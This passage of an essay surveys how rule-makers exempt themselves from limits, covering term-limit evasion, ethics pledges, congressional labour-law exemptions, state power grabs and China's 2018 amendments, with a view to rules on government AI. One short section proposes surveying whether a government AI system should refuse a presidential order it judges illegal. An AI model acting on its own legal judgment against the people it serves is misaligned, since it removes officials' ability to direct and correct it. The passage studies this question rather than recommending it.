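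Views of unilateral action also depend on the alternative. In the experiments on unilateral action, respondents compared an order with a law that achieved the same policy, so they could object to the method without giving up the result. Under divided government there may be no such law, and a president's supporters have to choose between the order and no policy change. That may be why the public dislikes unilateral power in general but still accepts a good deal of government by executive order.

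Reeves and Rogowski quote the presidency scholar George Edwards, who wrote that Americans are sceptical of authority but may admire its exercise "as long as it is over others." His remark fits both sets of findings.

### Testing this on government AI

Researchers could build on these designs by asking survey respondents whether an AI system should refuse a presidential order it believes is illegal. They would randomly vary whether the president is described as belonging to the respondent's party, the other party, or no stated party. They could also vary whether the rule on refusal starts now or after the next election, and whether the president's exemption is written into the rule or granted by waiver.

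On the existing evidence, most people would probably want the system to refuse a president whose party isn't stated, and fewer would want it to refuse a president of their own party. Most of a president's supporters reject something as flagrant as shutting down Congress. A waiver directing government AI to accept his lawyers' reading of the law deserves particular attention because it would look much more like an executive order, the one item on the list that most respondents accepted.

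Such a survey would show how much support a president might lose over an exemption, but not what he would choose. The students had little to lose and the voters had no power to exercise, whereas a head of government has lawyers, a party to manage and enemies who may prosecute him. Those pressures could make him more self-serving than a student rolling dice, or more careful, as players are when the other side can reject their offer. The rules officeholders have adopted are better evidence of which effect is stronger.

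## Statistical studies of courts, agencies, transparency laws and term limits

Enough officeholders have adopted limits on their own offices that researchers can compare them with officeholders who didn't. Rules on government AI are too new for such comparisons, so the nearest evidence comes from studies of independent courts, agency procedures, freedom-of-information laws and presidential term limits. Most of these studies test the insurance motive by measuring whether incumbents accept more limits when they are more likely to lose office. The studies of term limits also show what presidents do as they approach the limit.

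### Courts in the American states

Politicians have reasons both to want independent judges and to fear them. Hanssen (2004), in *Is There a Politically Optimal Level of Judicial Independence?*, points out that independent courts make current policy harder for a later government to change, but may also make policy themselves. As a hypothetical example, suppose a governing party cares only about keeping one law. If the courts obey the government, the law survives only while the party stays in office. If the courts are independent, the law has a 70% chance of surviving whoever governs. The party should then want independent courts only if its chance of staying in office is below 70%.

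Hanssen tested a model of this trade-off on the judicial institutions of the American states. He found that the states where the two parties competed most closely had the arrangements that do most for judges' independence, as the insurance motive predicts. The states share a federal constitution and a party system, so they are easier to compare than countries. But states with close elections may differ in other ways, such as having better-organised lawyers who campaign for independent judges. No governor in the sample could cancel the next election, so we can't infer from the result what a leader with that power would choose.

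Close competition could also have the opposite effect, depending on the judges' political views, which a measure of competition alone does not capture. A party that expects to lose has little reason to make judges independent if they sympathise with its rival, and a party that is sure of winning may willingly do so if they share its views.

### Courts in new democracies

Comparisons between countries have mostly used new democracies, where parties negotiated over a court before they knew who would win the first elections. *The Political Origins of the New Constitutionalism* (Hirschl 2004) summarises two sets of these comparisons. One, by Tom Ginsburg, covers three Asian countries that became democracies in the late 1980s and early 1990s. In South Korea, three parties of roughly equal strength were deadlocked, and in 1988 they created a relatively strong constitutional court. Mongolia's former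 communist party was strong but couldn't dictate terms, and the country got a moderately independent court. In Taiwan, a single dominant party controlled the transition, and the court stayed weak.

Pedro Magalhães found the same pattern in southern Europe. No single party dominated Spain or Portugal after their dictatorships fell in the mid-1970s, and both soon adopted strong constitutional review. Greece had a similar authoritarian past and legal tradition, but one party held over 70% of the assembly's seats and didn't have to worry about elections straight after the new constitution. Greece did not adopt constitutional review of legislation.

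Six countries are enough to illustrate the insurance motive but too few to measure it. Because all six were moving to democracy, they provide little evidence about established democracies, or about dictatorships where nobody expects to lose an election.

### Hirschl's rival reading

Hirschl accepts that insurance explains much about transitions, but argues that it doesn't explain why countries strengthen their courts when no change of regime is under way. Israel did so in 1992 by passing two Basic Laws that protected certain rights. Leading members of Likud, then in government, and of Labour, its main opponent and longtime rival, supported the reform, as did members of the left-wing party Meretz. This coalition would be hard to explain if each party had only wanted protection from the other.

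Hirschl's own explanation, which he calls "hegemonic preservation", is that established elites move decisions to judges when they are losing influence over elected bodies. Politicians who fear the growing influence of previously excluded groups join with business leaders who want protection from state intervention and with judges who want more authority. The politicians may come from several parties and share a way of life more than a party programme. *The Political Origins of Judicial Empowerment through Constitutionalization* (2000) applies the argument to Israel, Canada, New Zealand and South Africa.

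The strategy works best when the public considers judges impartial, elites largely control judicial appointments, and judges predictably share the elites' preferences. Politicians can then lose a vote in parliament and still expect to win in court. They accept a limit on parliament because they expect it to restrict their rivals more than themselves.

Hirschl contrasts this with the view that a society binds itself against its own future errors, for which he cites Elster's *Ulysses and the Sirens*. By then Elster had abandoned that account of what constitution-makers intend. Hirschl's main objection is that the view doesn't explain timing, such as why Canadians adopted their charter of rights in 1982 rather than a decade earlier.

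The insurance account and Hirschl's differ over what sort of court politicians want. A party seeking insurance can accept a neutral court, since the worst outcome for it is a court that its rival controls. An elite trying to preserve its influence wants a friendly court and will try to keep control of appointments. Either motive can produce a court that is formally independent of the government, so researchers can't distinguish the two using scores of formal independence alone. Information about who chooses the judges, and whom their decisions favour, would help.

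The evidence for Hirschl's account is also limited. All four countries he studied strengthened their courts, though he says a theory of reform must explain why reform fails to happen elsewhere. A fair test would include divided countries where a threatened elite had sympathetic judges and still left power with parliament. Without such cases, it is too easy to find an anxious elite behind every reform. His account is still a useful warning about rules for state AI, because an incumbent who lets a court decide what government AI may do gives up much less if he expects the judges to agree with him for the next twenty years.

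### Procedures for state agencies

An administrative procedure act sets out the steps that agencies must follow when they make rules or decide cases. McCubbins, Noll and Weingast, who write together as McNollgast, explained the federal act of 1946 as Democratic insurance against a Republican president. In *The Political Origins of the Administrative Procedure Act*, they also ask why the legislation took a decade of debate to pass.

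The federal act is only one case, and the vote on it is hard to square with the theory. *The Reasoning State*, a book discussed on Notice & Comment, the blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation, notes that the vote in Congress was essentially unanimous. If Democrats wanted to restrict a future Republican president, Republicans who expected to win the presidency had a reason to vote no. But Republicans may have cared more about limiting Democratic agencies immediately. In that case, each party was binding the other, but at different times. The book argues that politicians' wish to control agencies can't by itself explain the act.

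State governments offer more cases. Rui de Figueiredo's model of alternating parties predicts that weak groups will protect their programmes when they briefly win power. In *The Political Economy of State-Level Administrative Procedure Acts*, de Figueiredo and Richard Vanden Bergh (2004) used states' decisions to test five hypotheses from earlier theories about when a state will adopt such an act, because those theories had rarely been checked against evidence.

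In *Administrative Procedure Acts as a Mechanism of Political Control*, Acs and Ruder (2011) think that the idea of "locking in" a majority's policies is useful for understanding procedures in general, but doubt that it explains why politicians passed the federal and state administrative procedure acts. A later review, *Politics, Institutions and Administrative Procedure*, concludes that research on when states adopt or amend these acts is inconclusive and that much more comprehensive data are needed.

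Even a clear link between close elections and procedure acts would be ambiguous, because procedures also help incumbents control their own subordinates. A governor may sign a procedure act to control his officials better this year, regardless of who wins the next election.

### Freedom-of-information laws

A freedom-of-information law lets citizens, journalists and opposition parties demand government records. This makes it riskier for politicians to use their offices for private gain, and the law can affect the government that passes it as well as later ones. Berliner (2014), in *The political origins of transparency*, asks why over eighty countries passed such laws despite this risk to politicians. He argues that politicians who are unsure of keeping power want access to the government's records if they end up in opposition.

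Berliner used event-history models to relate conditions in a country to how long it took to pass a transparency law. He found that governments were more likely to pass one when opposition parties posed a credible threat and when control of the executive had changed often in recent years. But countries with strong oppositions tend to have a freer press and more active campaigners, who also push for transparency.

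Comparing regions of one country avoids some of these problems. Berliner and Erlich (2015), in *Competing for Transparency*, studied access-to-information laws in 31 Mexican states and the Federal District. More politically competitive states passed their laws sooner, even after allowing for the party in power and corruption. Because Mexican states hold elections and inaugurate governments at different times, the study could compare several explanations of why competition matters, and the insurance explanation fitted best.

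Outside pressure can also produce these laws. In OpenGlobalRights' *Open budgets, open politics?*, Berliner notes that donors and lenders can push a government towards openness, but that politicians can easily respond with "window dressing". Such politicians would pass a law to gain credibility, with little intention of keeping to it. His dissertation, *Institutionalizing Transparency*, reports that most countries with these laws do implement and enforce them. But even conscientious enforcement in every ministry doesn't constrain the president's own office if the law exempts it.

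### Autocrats who start weak

Anne Meng studies leaders who may not face a competitive election. Her book *Constraining Dictatorship* (2020) examines constitutional term limits, rules of succession and the sharing of cabinet posts. Its setting is post-colonial sub-Saharan Africa, according to the book's page on New Books Network. The relevant measure here is how strong a leader is, compared with other members of the elite, when he takes power.

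Meng finds that leaders who enter office weak are more likely to accept such institutions. A strong leader has little reason to share power because he is hard to remove. Like Myerson's leader before a battle, a weak leader can't get anyone to believe a bare promise to reward loyalty. In *Why Do Leaders Institutionalize?*, Meng argues that he solves this problem by giving potential rebels cabinet posts and constitutional rights.

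Weak leaders seem to benefit from accepting these limits. Those who did faced fewer coup attempts and stayed in office longer than those who refused. Unlike insurance against electoral defeat, these limits give power to people who can use it against the leader himself.

The main difficulty, discussed in Scope Conditions' *The Autocrat's Gambit, with Anne Meng*, is measuring a leader's strength. Researchers can't directly observe how many officers would have joined a coup. They also can't infer that a leader was weak from the fact that he shared power, since that would assume what they are trying to prove. Even with a good measure, it may be too generous to say that weak leaders "accept" limits. If generals who could depose a new president demand the defence ministry, they are binding him at least as much as he is binding himself. The effect on other citizens may be the same, but the limit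 will last only while the generals can still threaten him.

### Do presidents leave when their terms end?

The best evidence on whether officeholders obey limits comes from term limits, because it is easy to tell when one applies. In the largest count, *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion*, Versteeg, Horley, Meng and colleagues (2020) identified 234 occasions in 106 countries between 2000 and August 2018 when a president's permitted time in office was due to end. They used news reports and scholarship to find out how each president responded.

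They counted 60 attempts to get round the limit, of which 40 succeeded. They included any formal step, such as a proposed amendment or a court case, and informal efforts in which the president took concrete steps and provoked serious unrest. They counted Zambia's Frederick Chiluba as a failure because he dropped an amendment the day before it was due to reach parliament. They did not count Donald Trump's jokes about staying on.

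| Main method | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Amend the constitution | 40 | 25 |
| Write a new constitution and restart the count of terms | 5 | 5 |
| Have the courts reinterpret the limit | 6 | 5 |
| Install a successor he can control | 6 | 2 |
| Delay the election | 3 | 3 |

Versteeg and colleagues report that about a third of presidents who reached the end of their terms tried to evade term limits, or about half when the strongest democracies are excluded. Sixty attempts on 234 occasions is closer to a quarter, presumably because the one-third figure leaves out presidents who lost office or left before their terms ended. Six of the 60 attempts would have benefited a former or future president rather than the incumbent.

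None of these presidents ignored the constitution outright. *On the Evasion of Executive Term Limits* (Ginsburg, Melton and Elkins, 2011) lists nine older cases, between 1870 and 1993, of leaders who did. Modern presidents prefer to change the rule or its meaning first. All sixteen who tried to abolish the limit by amendment succeeded, but only four of the fifteen who asked for an extra term did. Versteeg and colleagues suggest that presidents who can abolish the limit do so, while those who are less sure of their power ask for less, so the difference in success rates does not show that asking for more is the better strategy.

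Courts did little to protect term limits. Colombia's constitutional court, which stopped Álvaro Uribe from seeking a third term, was the only court in the study to stop an attempt to evade them. Niger's court tried and failed. Judges helped in some way in 30% of the successful cases, for instance by ruling that a president's first term didn't count. This supports the suspicion that officeholders who control how a rule is interpreted can exempt themselves from it, even when the rule is as simple as "two terms".

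Public resistance was more effective. Twelve of the fifteen failed amendments met opposition that the president hadn't expected. In Burkina Faso and Paraguay, protesters set fire to parliament buildings. A coalition of parties, unions, clergy and students can organise much more easily against an amendment, which is public and has a date, than against a quiet change in how officials interpret a rule.

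The two-thirds success rate also covers only presidents who tried to stay, so it cannot be read as the chance that any president would succeed if he tried. Many who expected to fail never tried, and the limit was working if it discouraged them. Others may have been tired, ill or content to leave. The data do not show why these presidents left.

Officeholders may be more willing to obey milder limits. *Constitutional End Games* (Dixon and Landau 2020) argues that a would-be authoritarian is more likely to step down if he can return after a break. The break also gives other politicians time to build support. The same reasoning might favour suspending a president's control over government AI during an election campaign, since he would resent that less than losing control permanently.

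The count stops in August 2018 and omits presidents whose terms had not yet run out, including Xi Jinping, although China had already abolished its limit. He began a third term in 2023. Newer research has looked at amendment procedures rather than extending the count. *Legalistic autocrats* (2025) compares countries where the two chambers vote jointly on amendments with countries where they vote separately. Joint voting could greatly help a president who controls only the larger chamber. For example, if 200 deputies and 50 senators vote together, a president with 170 loyal deputies has a two-thirds majority without any senators, who could have blocked the amendment in a separate vote.

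### Insurance or self-restraint?

Two countries might pass transparency laws in the same year, when their governments are equally likely to lose the next election. In the first, the law applies to the prime minister's records at once. In the second, it starts after the election and never covers the prime minister's office. The two laws would look identical in a dataset that records only the date of passage, even though only the first prime minister has limited himself.

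Most of the research on adoption has this problem. A link between close elections and independent courts shows when politicians want such courts, but not whether they kept a way to avoid them. This matters most when predicting what secure incumbents will accept, since they have little need for insurance against losing office.

Berliner and Erlich's Mexican results are the best evidence that officeholders accept limits as insurance against losing office, because they compare explanations that a simple measure of competition would combine. Meng's results are the best evidence that rulers sometimes accept limits that apply to them immediately, because the institutions she studies give other people the means to remove the ruler. Neither study suggests that a leader safe from both elections and coups would accept such limits.

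Versteeg and colleagues found three term-limit amendments in which the exemption is unmistakable, because they relaxed the limit for the incumbent alone. One of them, Rwanda's in 2015, gave Paul Kagame one more seven-year term and set a new limit of two five-year terms, which would apply to him only after the seven-year term. He could therefore stay until 2034, while his successors would get ten years at most. A dataset that recorded only whether Rwanda has a term limit would show no change.

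Tajikistan's president, Emomali Rahmon, made a real concession by accepting a term limit when he needed peace with his opponents, but he got rid of it before it required him to leave. As part of the 1997 settlement that ended the country's civil war, the two sides agreed to limit the president to a single seven-year term, partly to give Islamist politicians a chance at the office. Rahmon, who was already president, won the 1999 election under that rule and was due to leave in 2006. In 2003 he held a referendum that allowed two seven-year terms and restarted the count. Another referendum in 2016 removed the limit altogether.

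## Historical cases in which rule-makers bound others and stayed free

Rahmon and Kagame shaped term limits to suit themselves, but democracies also grant exemptions from their rules. The term limit on American presidents exempted the president in office when Congress proposed it, and Congress set no term limit for its own members.

### The Twenty-second Amendment

Franklin Roosevelt broke a tradition dating from George Washington when he won a third term in 1940, and he won a fourth in 1944. Republicans won control of Congress in 1946 and quickly proposed a constitutional amendment barring anyone from being elected president more than twice. They said they wanted to turn Washington's tradition into law so that no president could use the office to stay in power indefinitely. Congress passed the amendment on 21 March 1947, and the states finished ratifying it on 27 February 1951, according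 to the National Constitution Center's *22nd Amendment*.

Under the amendment's first section, reprinted in the Constitution Annotated's *Twenty-Second Amendment* (2022), the limit "shall not apply to any person holding the office of President" when Congress proposed it, which exempted Harry Truman. Anyone else who has served more than two years of another president's term can be elected only once. Truman had served nearly all of Roosevelt's fourth term, so without the exemption he could not have been elected again after 1948. He remained eligible in 1952 and withdrew only after losing the New Hampshire primary.

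Truman's opponents exempted him from the Twenty-second Amendment's term limit, and he had no veto over it because presidents can't veto constitutional amendments. His opponents had good reason to exempt him. A limit that applied to Truman would have looked like a plan to get rid of him, and Democratic state legislatures would have been less willing to ratify it. The exemption ended with his career, but the limit remained, and the first president it stopped from running again was a Republican, Dwight Eisenhower. The limit is about as hard to undo as any rule in American law, since repeal takes two-thirds of each house of Congress and three-quarters of the states.

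Congress's treatment of itself is harder to defend. When Senator W. Lee O'Daniel of Texas proposed term limits for members of Congress as well, the Senate rejected the idea 82 to 1. One reasonable argument for the difference is that a president alone commands the armed forces and the executive branch, whereas a senator has one vote among many, and that a legislature full of newcomers might be worse at checking a president. This argument works for ordinary members but less well for the committee chairmen of the time, who got their posts by seniority and could keep them for decades.

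### Two ethics pledges

Presidents have been just as willing to restrict the people who work for them. The White House's *Ethics Commitments by Executive Branch Appointees* (1993), an order Bill Clinton signed on his first day in office, required senior appointees to promise not to lobby their old agency for five years after leaving it, and never to work as agents of a foreign government or political party. The promise was a contract, and the attorney general could sue anyone who broke it.

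The order covered appointees of the president, the vice president or an agency head, so it didn't cover Clinton. He could waive it for any appointee, but he had to certify in writing that the waiver was in the public interest and publish the person's name and the reasons.

Donald Trump's order of January 2017 was broader in that it applied to all political appointees, not only senior ones, and banned gifts from lobbyists. Trump said appointees should focus on serving the public, not on the money they could later make by selling their influence. At the signing, WBUR (2017) reported, he joked that most of the people standing behind him "will not be able to go to work". But the text on the White House website let the president "or his designee" grant waivers without publishing them or giving a reason.

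In *Executive Order 13184*, Clinton (2000) revoked his ethics pledge, effective at noon on the day he left office, and released everyone who had signed it. Trump (2021) did the same in almost the same words. He signed the revocation on his last full day in office, and the White House published it shortly after one o'clock the next morning (CBS News, 2021). He gave no reason in the order (Bloomberg, 2021).

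Clinton's lawyer, Beth Nolan, defended revoking the pledge in *Statement by Counsel to the President Beth Nolan* (2000). She argued that the pledge existed to stop former officials from exploiting special access to their colleagues, which Clinton's officials would not have under a Republican administration. She added that the pledge had already served its other purpose of keeping appointees focused on their work, that revoking it would leave George W. Bush free to choose his own rules, and that the ordinary legal restrictions on former officials would still apply.

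The point about access is fair, though career civil servants who had worked with Clinton's appointees were staying on. But access doesn't explain why Clinton also lifted the lifetime ban on working for foreign governments, since a former trade official can be useful to a foreign government without any contacts in the White House. The point about Bush's freedom is weaker still. Clinton could have stopped requiring new appointees to sign while holding the old ones to the pledges they had signed, and Bush could have revoked the order himself on his first day.

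The revocation also meant that appointees who left early were restricted for longer than those who stayed. Someone who left in January 1997 had spent four years under the ban, while someone who stayed until the last day faced only the one-year bar set by Congress. If the real worry was access to a sitting administration, Clinton could have written that into the pledge at the start. Barack Obama came closer to doing so. His appointees promised not to lobby his administration after leaving it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Ethics Pledges and Other Executive Branch Appointee Restrictions Since 1993* (2021), so everyone could see that the restriction would end when his administration did.

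As a candidate in 2016, Trump promised to avoid the weakness in Clinton's pledge by asking Congress to pass a five-year lobbying ban into law "so that it cannot be lifted by executive order", as CBS News' *Donald Trump floats new lobbying bans* reported. Congress passed no such law, and four years later Trump lifted his own ban by executive order. When he returned to office in 2025, he revoked Joe Biden's pledge and did not replace it that day, according to the Campaign Legal Center's *On Day One of His Presidency, Trump Ignored Yet Another Ethics Norm*. In the Washington Examiner's *Watchdog groups press Trump to reimpose ethics executive order*, a campaigner asked why a president who favoured such a pledge in his first term would not want one in his second.

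Neither president ever explained why he had left himself out, though either could have said truthfully that voters choose a president and can judge him directly, and that former presidents seldom become lobbyists. The power to waive and revoke the restrictions mattered more than the president's own freedom to lobby, because it meant his appointees were bound only as long as he wanted them to be.

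### Congress and its own employment laws

Congress left itself out of its own rules for much longer. The Heritage Foundation's *Should Congress Be Above the Law?* gives the National Labor Relations Act of 1935 as an early example. Roll Call's *Living under the laws they make* (2025) adds the minimum wage law of 1938 and the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which prohibited discrimination at work. Members could therefore vote for a minimum wage without having to pay it. The exemption also covered the cleaners, police officers and librarians who worked for the legislative branch. The Office of Congressional Workplace Rights, which now enforces these laws in Congress, says the exemption lasted more than half a century.

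Defenders of the exemption cited the separation of powers, arguing that if the labour department could inspect senators' offices, a president could use inspections to harass opponents in the Senate. They also cited the constitutional clause that protects members from being questioned outside Congress about their speeches and debates. The risk of presidential harassment is serious, and anyone designing oversight of a legislature should take it into account, but it is a reason to keep enforcement away from the president's agencies rather than to exempt legislators from the rules. Senator Charles Grassley, who spent years trying to end the exemption, thought his colleagues mostly preferred to regulate themselves, and that self-regulation without a neutral third party "does not constitute credible regulation at all".

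The 1994 elections led Congress to end the exemption. Republicans had been in the minority in the House for forty years, so they could attack the exemption as a privilege of the people in charge. Before the vote, they promised in their Contract with America that laws applying to the rest of the country would apply equally to Congress. They won both chambers and passed the Congressional Accountability Act almost immediately, by 390 to 0 in the House and 98 to 1 in the Senate. Clinton signed it on 23 January 1995.

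This was real but mild self-binding, because the members who voted for the Act became employers whom their own staff could take to court. They wanted credibility with voters rather than lenders. But how much they would give up depended on the subject. A good many members would defend keeping their seats, though hardly any would defend being exempt from the minimum wage. The same Contract promised a vote on term limits, and in March 1995 the House voted for a twelve-year limit by only 227 to 204, well short of the two-thirds that a constitutional amendment needs.

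Congress also created its own office to handle discrimination claims from its staff. Most workers outside the legislative branch take such claims to a federal commission, but congressional staff go to this office, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Congressional Accountability Act's Employment Discrimination Provisions* (2026) explains. They can then either have a hearing there, with an eventual appeal to a federal court, or sue in a federal district court. The right to sue means Congress doesn't have the last word on whether it has broken the law. A former senior adviser at the office told Roll Call that it has become "a backwater agency" that waits for people to come through the door, but Grassley said he was perfectly happy with it.

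Some of the substantive regulations issued by the Office of Congressional Workplace Rights have no effect until Congress approves them. The office first submitted rules on disabled visitors' access to congressional buildings in 1997, and Congress had not approved any by the end of 2024. In 2022 the House approved rules letting its staff form unions, but the Senate did not. *Recommendations for Improvements to the Congressional Accountability Act* (2024), published by the office, lists laws that still don't cover the legislative branch as they cover other employers. The office has asked since 1996 for congressional staff to have the usual protection against losing their jobs for jury service, and since 1998 for them to have whistleblower protection. An earlier Fox News list of exemptions included the Freedom of Information Act, which requires agencies to disclose their records but does not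 apply to Congress.

Congress doesn't have to keep the injury records that it requires of private employers. This hampered the office's lawyers after the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021, when they tried to find out how Capitol Police officers had been hurt. The information they received was too sparse to show exactly how each officer had been injured, which made it much harder to recommend suitable protection.

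Another gap was probably an accident. In December 2022 Congress strengthened nursing mothers' right to breaks and a private room at work. But it deleted a section of the law that applied to Congress and put the improved version in a section that doesn't, so its own staff lost the protection they already had. Members have since introduced bills to fix this, but none had passed when the office reported two years later. Congress is exempt from a new employment law unless someone remembers to include it, so nobody had to argue for an exemption. The 1995 Act was meant to prevent such oversights by making committees explain how each employment bill applies to the legislative branch, but the requirement is only a rule of each house, which that house can change.

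Congress has tightened the law under the kind of pressure a legislature faces after a scandal, when voters are watching. Public money pays most awards and settlements, but since 2018 members have had to reimburse the Treasury when they personally harass someone or retaliate against a person who complains. They don't have to repay awards for other kinds of discrimination, though the Congressional Research Service notes that a bill introduced in the current Congress would change this. House rules now also block settlements of claims that a member personally discriminated, unless the member agrees to repay the money.

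Grassley hoped that living under the laws would persuade members to repeal the burdensome ones, but Congress's changes to employment law since 1995 have mostly added protections for workers. He wrote in 1998 that the same laws should apply to federal judges, but he now thinks the judiciary can police itself.

### Limits on incoming governors in North Carolina and Wisconsin

Presidents and members of Congress exempted themselves from rules about their own branch of government. In North Carolina and Wisconsin, legislators weakened offices that their party had just lost.

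North Carolina's Republican governor, Pat McCrory, narrowly lost to the Democrat Roy Cooper in November 2016, but Republicans kept the legislature. In December, before Cooper took office, they passed two laws, which McCrory signed. One required the state senate to approve the governor's cabinet and cut the number of state jobs he could fill with his own people from 1,500 to 425. The legislature had raised the number to 1,500 for McCrory. The other law divided the state elections board, where the governor's party had always had a majority, equally between the parties. A Republican would chair it in even-numbered years, when the state holds its most important elections.

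David Lewis, a senior Republican, said the legislature was taking back authority it had delegated to the executive. He admitted that the legislature might not have moved as fast if the election had gone the other way.

The courts upheld only part of the package. In January 2018 the state Supreme Court voted four to three to strike down a revised version of the elections board because it left the governor too little control over how officials carried out the law. In December the court upheld the senate's power to approve the cabinet. Voters rejected a constitutional amendment that would have created an evenly divided board.

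Republicans tried again after another Democrat, Josh Stein, won the governorship in 2024. They had just lost, by a single seat, the majority they needed to override vetoes, but the outgoing legislature could still meet, and it overrode Cooper's veto of a bill presented as relief for victims of Hurricane Helene. The bill moved the power to appoint the elections board from the governor to the state auditor, an office a Republican had just won. It also prevented the attorney general, a Democrat, from arguing in court against the legislature's view of state law. Trial judges ruled in April 2025 that the transfer of the appointment power was unconstitutional, but an appeals court suspended their ruling a week later, and the auditor appointed a Republican majority. In May the state Supreme Court let the new board stay in place while the case continued.

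The 2016 elections law, which created an evenly divided board, has merit on its own, since many people with no loyalty to either party think that no party should control the counting of votes. But Republicans had not wanted such a board while McCrory was governor, and in 2024, once they could decide which party would hold a majority, they chose a board that had one.

In December 2018, after Wisconsin's Republican governor, Scott Walker, and attorney general had both lost to Democrats, the state's Republicans required a legislative committee to approve many of the new attorney general's settlements. They also gave legislators more say over changes to welfare programmes, and stopped the new governor, Tony Evers, from choosing the head of the state's economic development agency until September 2019. Because this last limit was temporary, it is hard to explain as a principle about how much power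 governors should have.

Robin Vos, the speaker of the state assembly, said the legislature might have given the executive too much power and should restore the balance. He also said Evers was a very liberal governor who would enact policies that Republicans opposed. Walker signed the laws and defended them by pointing out that his successor would still have one of the strongest vetoes in the country.

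Most of the Wisconsin laws survived for some time. The state Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that the legislature had been entitled to hold the session. In 2020 it upheld most of the provisions against a broad challenge but struck down new restrictions on the guidance that agencies publish, and it left room for narrower challenges. In June 2025 the court ruled unanimously that legislators could not veto settlements in civil enforcement cases or in cases brought for state agencies.

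The strongest defence of both legislatures is that checking the executive is their job. State legislatures decide how much power to delegate to a governor, and they may sensibly change their minds. The French assembly also bound a rival in 1791 when it kept the king's regiments at a distance, and few people now criticise it for that. Democrats in North Carolina had done much the same after a Republican won the lieutenant governorship in 1988, when they took away most of his powers in the state senate.

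The timing weakens this defence. For years these legislators had let governors of their own party use the powers they now found excessive. They also kept control of repeal, so a Republican legislature can restore the powers whenever a Republican wins, while a Democratic governor can't restore them without the legislature. Such limits also damage the kind of bargain that Stephenson describes, in which each party leaves the other's institutions alone, because Democrats who win these legislatures will have less reason to hold back.

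### China in March 2018

In the American cases, courts, voters or a rival party could at least contest the result. China's legislature, the National People's Congress, is subject to the Communist Party's leadership. On 11 March 2018 it amended the constitution by 2,958 votes to two, with three abstentions. The amendment removed the president's limit of two consecutive five-year terms. It also created the supervision commissions, a new branch of the state with authority over everyone who exercises public power. A few days later the same session passed the law that set out the commissions' powers.

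Chinese officials defended removing the presidential term limit as a matter of consistency. Xi Jinping was general secretary of the Communist Party, chairman of its military commission and president of the state. Only the presidency had a term limit, and officials said all three posts should follow the same rule. The party's newspaper, *People's Daily*, denied that the change meant lifelong tenure.

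This argument has some merit. The presidency is the weakest of the three posts, and Xi could have given it up in 2023 and still run the country. Splitting the posts between different people could also have created rival centres of power. But the leadership could have achieved consistency by adding limits to the other two posts, and even a weak limit can matter if people can use it to predict when a change will come. Xi's two predecessors had each served two terms as president, so ambitious officials could plan on a succession in 2023. After the amendment, they had no date on which to act together, as Levinson's account of coordination would predict.

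The case for the supervision commissions was better. The party's discipline inspectors could investigate only party members, which left out many managers, teachers and officials. They had also detained suspects in secret, with no basis in law. The new law replaced this practice with detention limited to three months normally and six at most. The written limit was an improvement, although suspects still had no right to a lawyer while detained.

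No clause exempts the president from supervision, which on paper covers anyone who exercises public power. But the national commission shares its offices and staff with the party's discipline inspectors, who work under the Central Committee that Xi leads. An investigator who investigated Xi would be investigating his own superior. So the session removed the one formal limit on how long Xi could hold the presidency and tightened the limits on the millions of officials below him. Some local authorities have also used AI to monitor these officials.

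### How openly the rule-makers exempted themselves

The table shows what each rule-maker did. In the last column, "by name" means the text states the exemption, and "by omission" means the text leaves out the exempt people without saying so.

| Rule | Whose options shrank | From when | Who could undo it | How the rule-makers or incumbent stayed free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty-second Amendment | Later presidents | After Truman | Congress and the states together | Truman by name, members of Congress by omission |
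| Ethics pledges | Appointees | On appointment | The president alone | By omission, with control of waiver and repeal |
| Employment laws before 1995 | Other employers | At once | Congress, with the president's signature or over his veto | Mostly by omission |
| North Carolina and Wisconsin laws | Newly elected rivals | As the rivals took office, or soon after | The legislature, subject to veto; courts in part | By omission, with the limits placed on offices their party had lost |
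| China's supervision law | Officials below the leader | At once | A legislature that the party controls | By control of the investigators |

Of these cases, only the Twenty-second Amendment expressly exempts a particular person, Harry Truman, and he didn't help write it. That is probably no coincidence. Congress could exempt Truman openly because it was doing a favour to an opponent. Rule-makers who want to exempt themselves do better to define the rule so that it doesn't cover them, because then there is no exemption clause for anyone to quote. A rule for "appointees", for example, leaves out the president who appoints them.

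In most of these cases, the rule-makers also kept the power to waive, enforce or repeal the rule, and that power was often more useful to them than being left out of the rule. Trump, for example, could have signed his own pledge in 2017 and still released himself when he released everyone else in 2021.

In public, the rule-makers mostly justified the limits rather than their own exemptions. Clinton and Trump explained why officials should not profit from their contacts, and the Chinese leadership explained why fighting corruption required stronger investigators. These reasons were sound, and would have been equally sound if the limits had applied to the people who announced them. When rule-makers did defend their own freedom, as Congress did by citing the separation of powers, they raised a valid concern about who should enforce the rule. Congress eventually accepted that a separate enforcer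 and a right to sue could meet that concern, but only after voters had made the exemption politically hard to keep.

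## Historical cases in which officeholders were bound by their own rules

Some rulers have lost things they badly wanted because of rules they had made or accepted. These cases are the best evidence against Seip's remark that people in politics never try to bind themselves. A British prime minister gave up the choice of election date, a Chilean dictator lost a vote that his own constitution required, and English monarchs after 1688 could no longer borrow money and decide later whether to repay it. In each case, the rule also depended on someone who could refuse the ruler.

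### Britain's Fixed-term Parliaments Act

Until 2011, British prime ministers chose when to hold elections, within a five-year maximum, by asking the monarch to dissolve Parliament. David Cameron gave up this power because his Conservatives fell short of a majority in the 2010 election and needed the Liberal Democrats to reach one. The Liberal Democrats had reason to fear that he would call another election as soon as the polls suggested he could govern without them.

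The Conservatives and Liberal Democrats agreed to hold the next election on the first Thursday of May 2015. According to the official notes to the *Fixed-term Parliaments Act 2011* (2011), their coalition programme allowed an earlier election only if 55% of MPs voted for it. This threshold suited both partners because the Conservatives held 47% of the seats and the Liberal Democrats 9%, so they could call an early election together, but neither could do so alone. Even if the Liberal Democrats had joined with every party except the Conservatives, they would have had only 53%.

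The Institute for Government's *Fixed-term Parliaments Act* explains that the Act raised the threshold for an early election to two-thirds of all MPs, or 434. The coalition would therefore have needed opposition votes to call one. An early election could also follow if the government lost a vote of no confidence and no government won the House's confidence within 14 days. The notes to the *Fixed-term Parliaments Act 2011* add that the Queen kept no residual power to dissolve Parliament, so a prime minister could not get round the Act by appealing to her.

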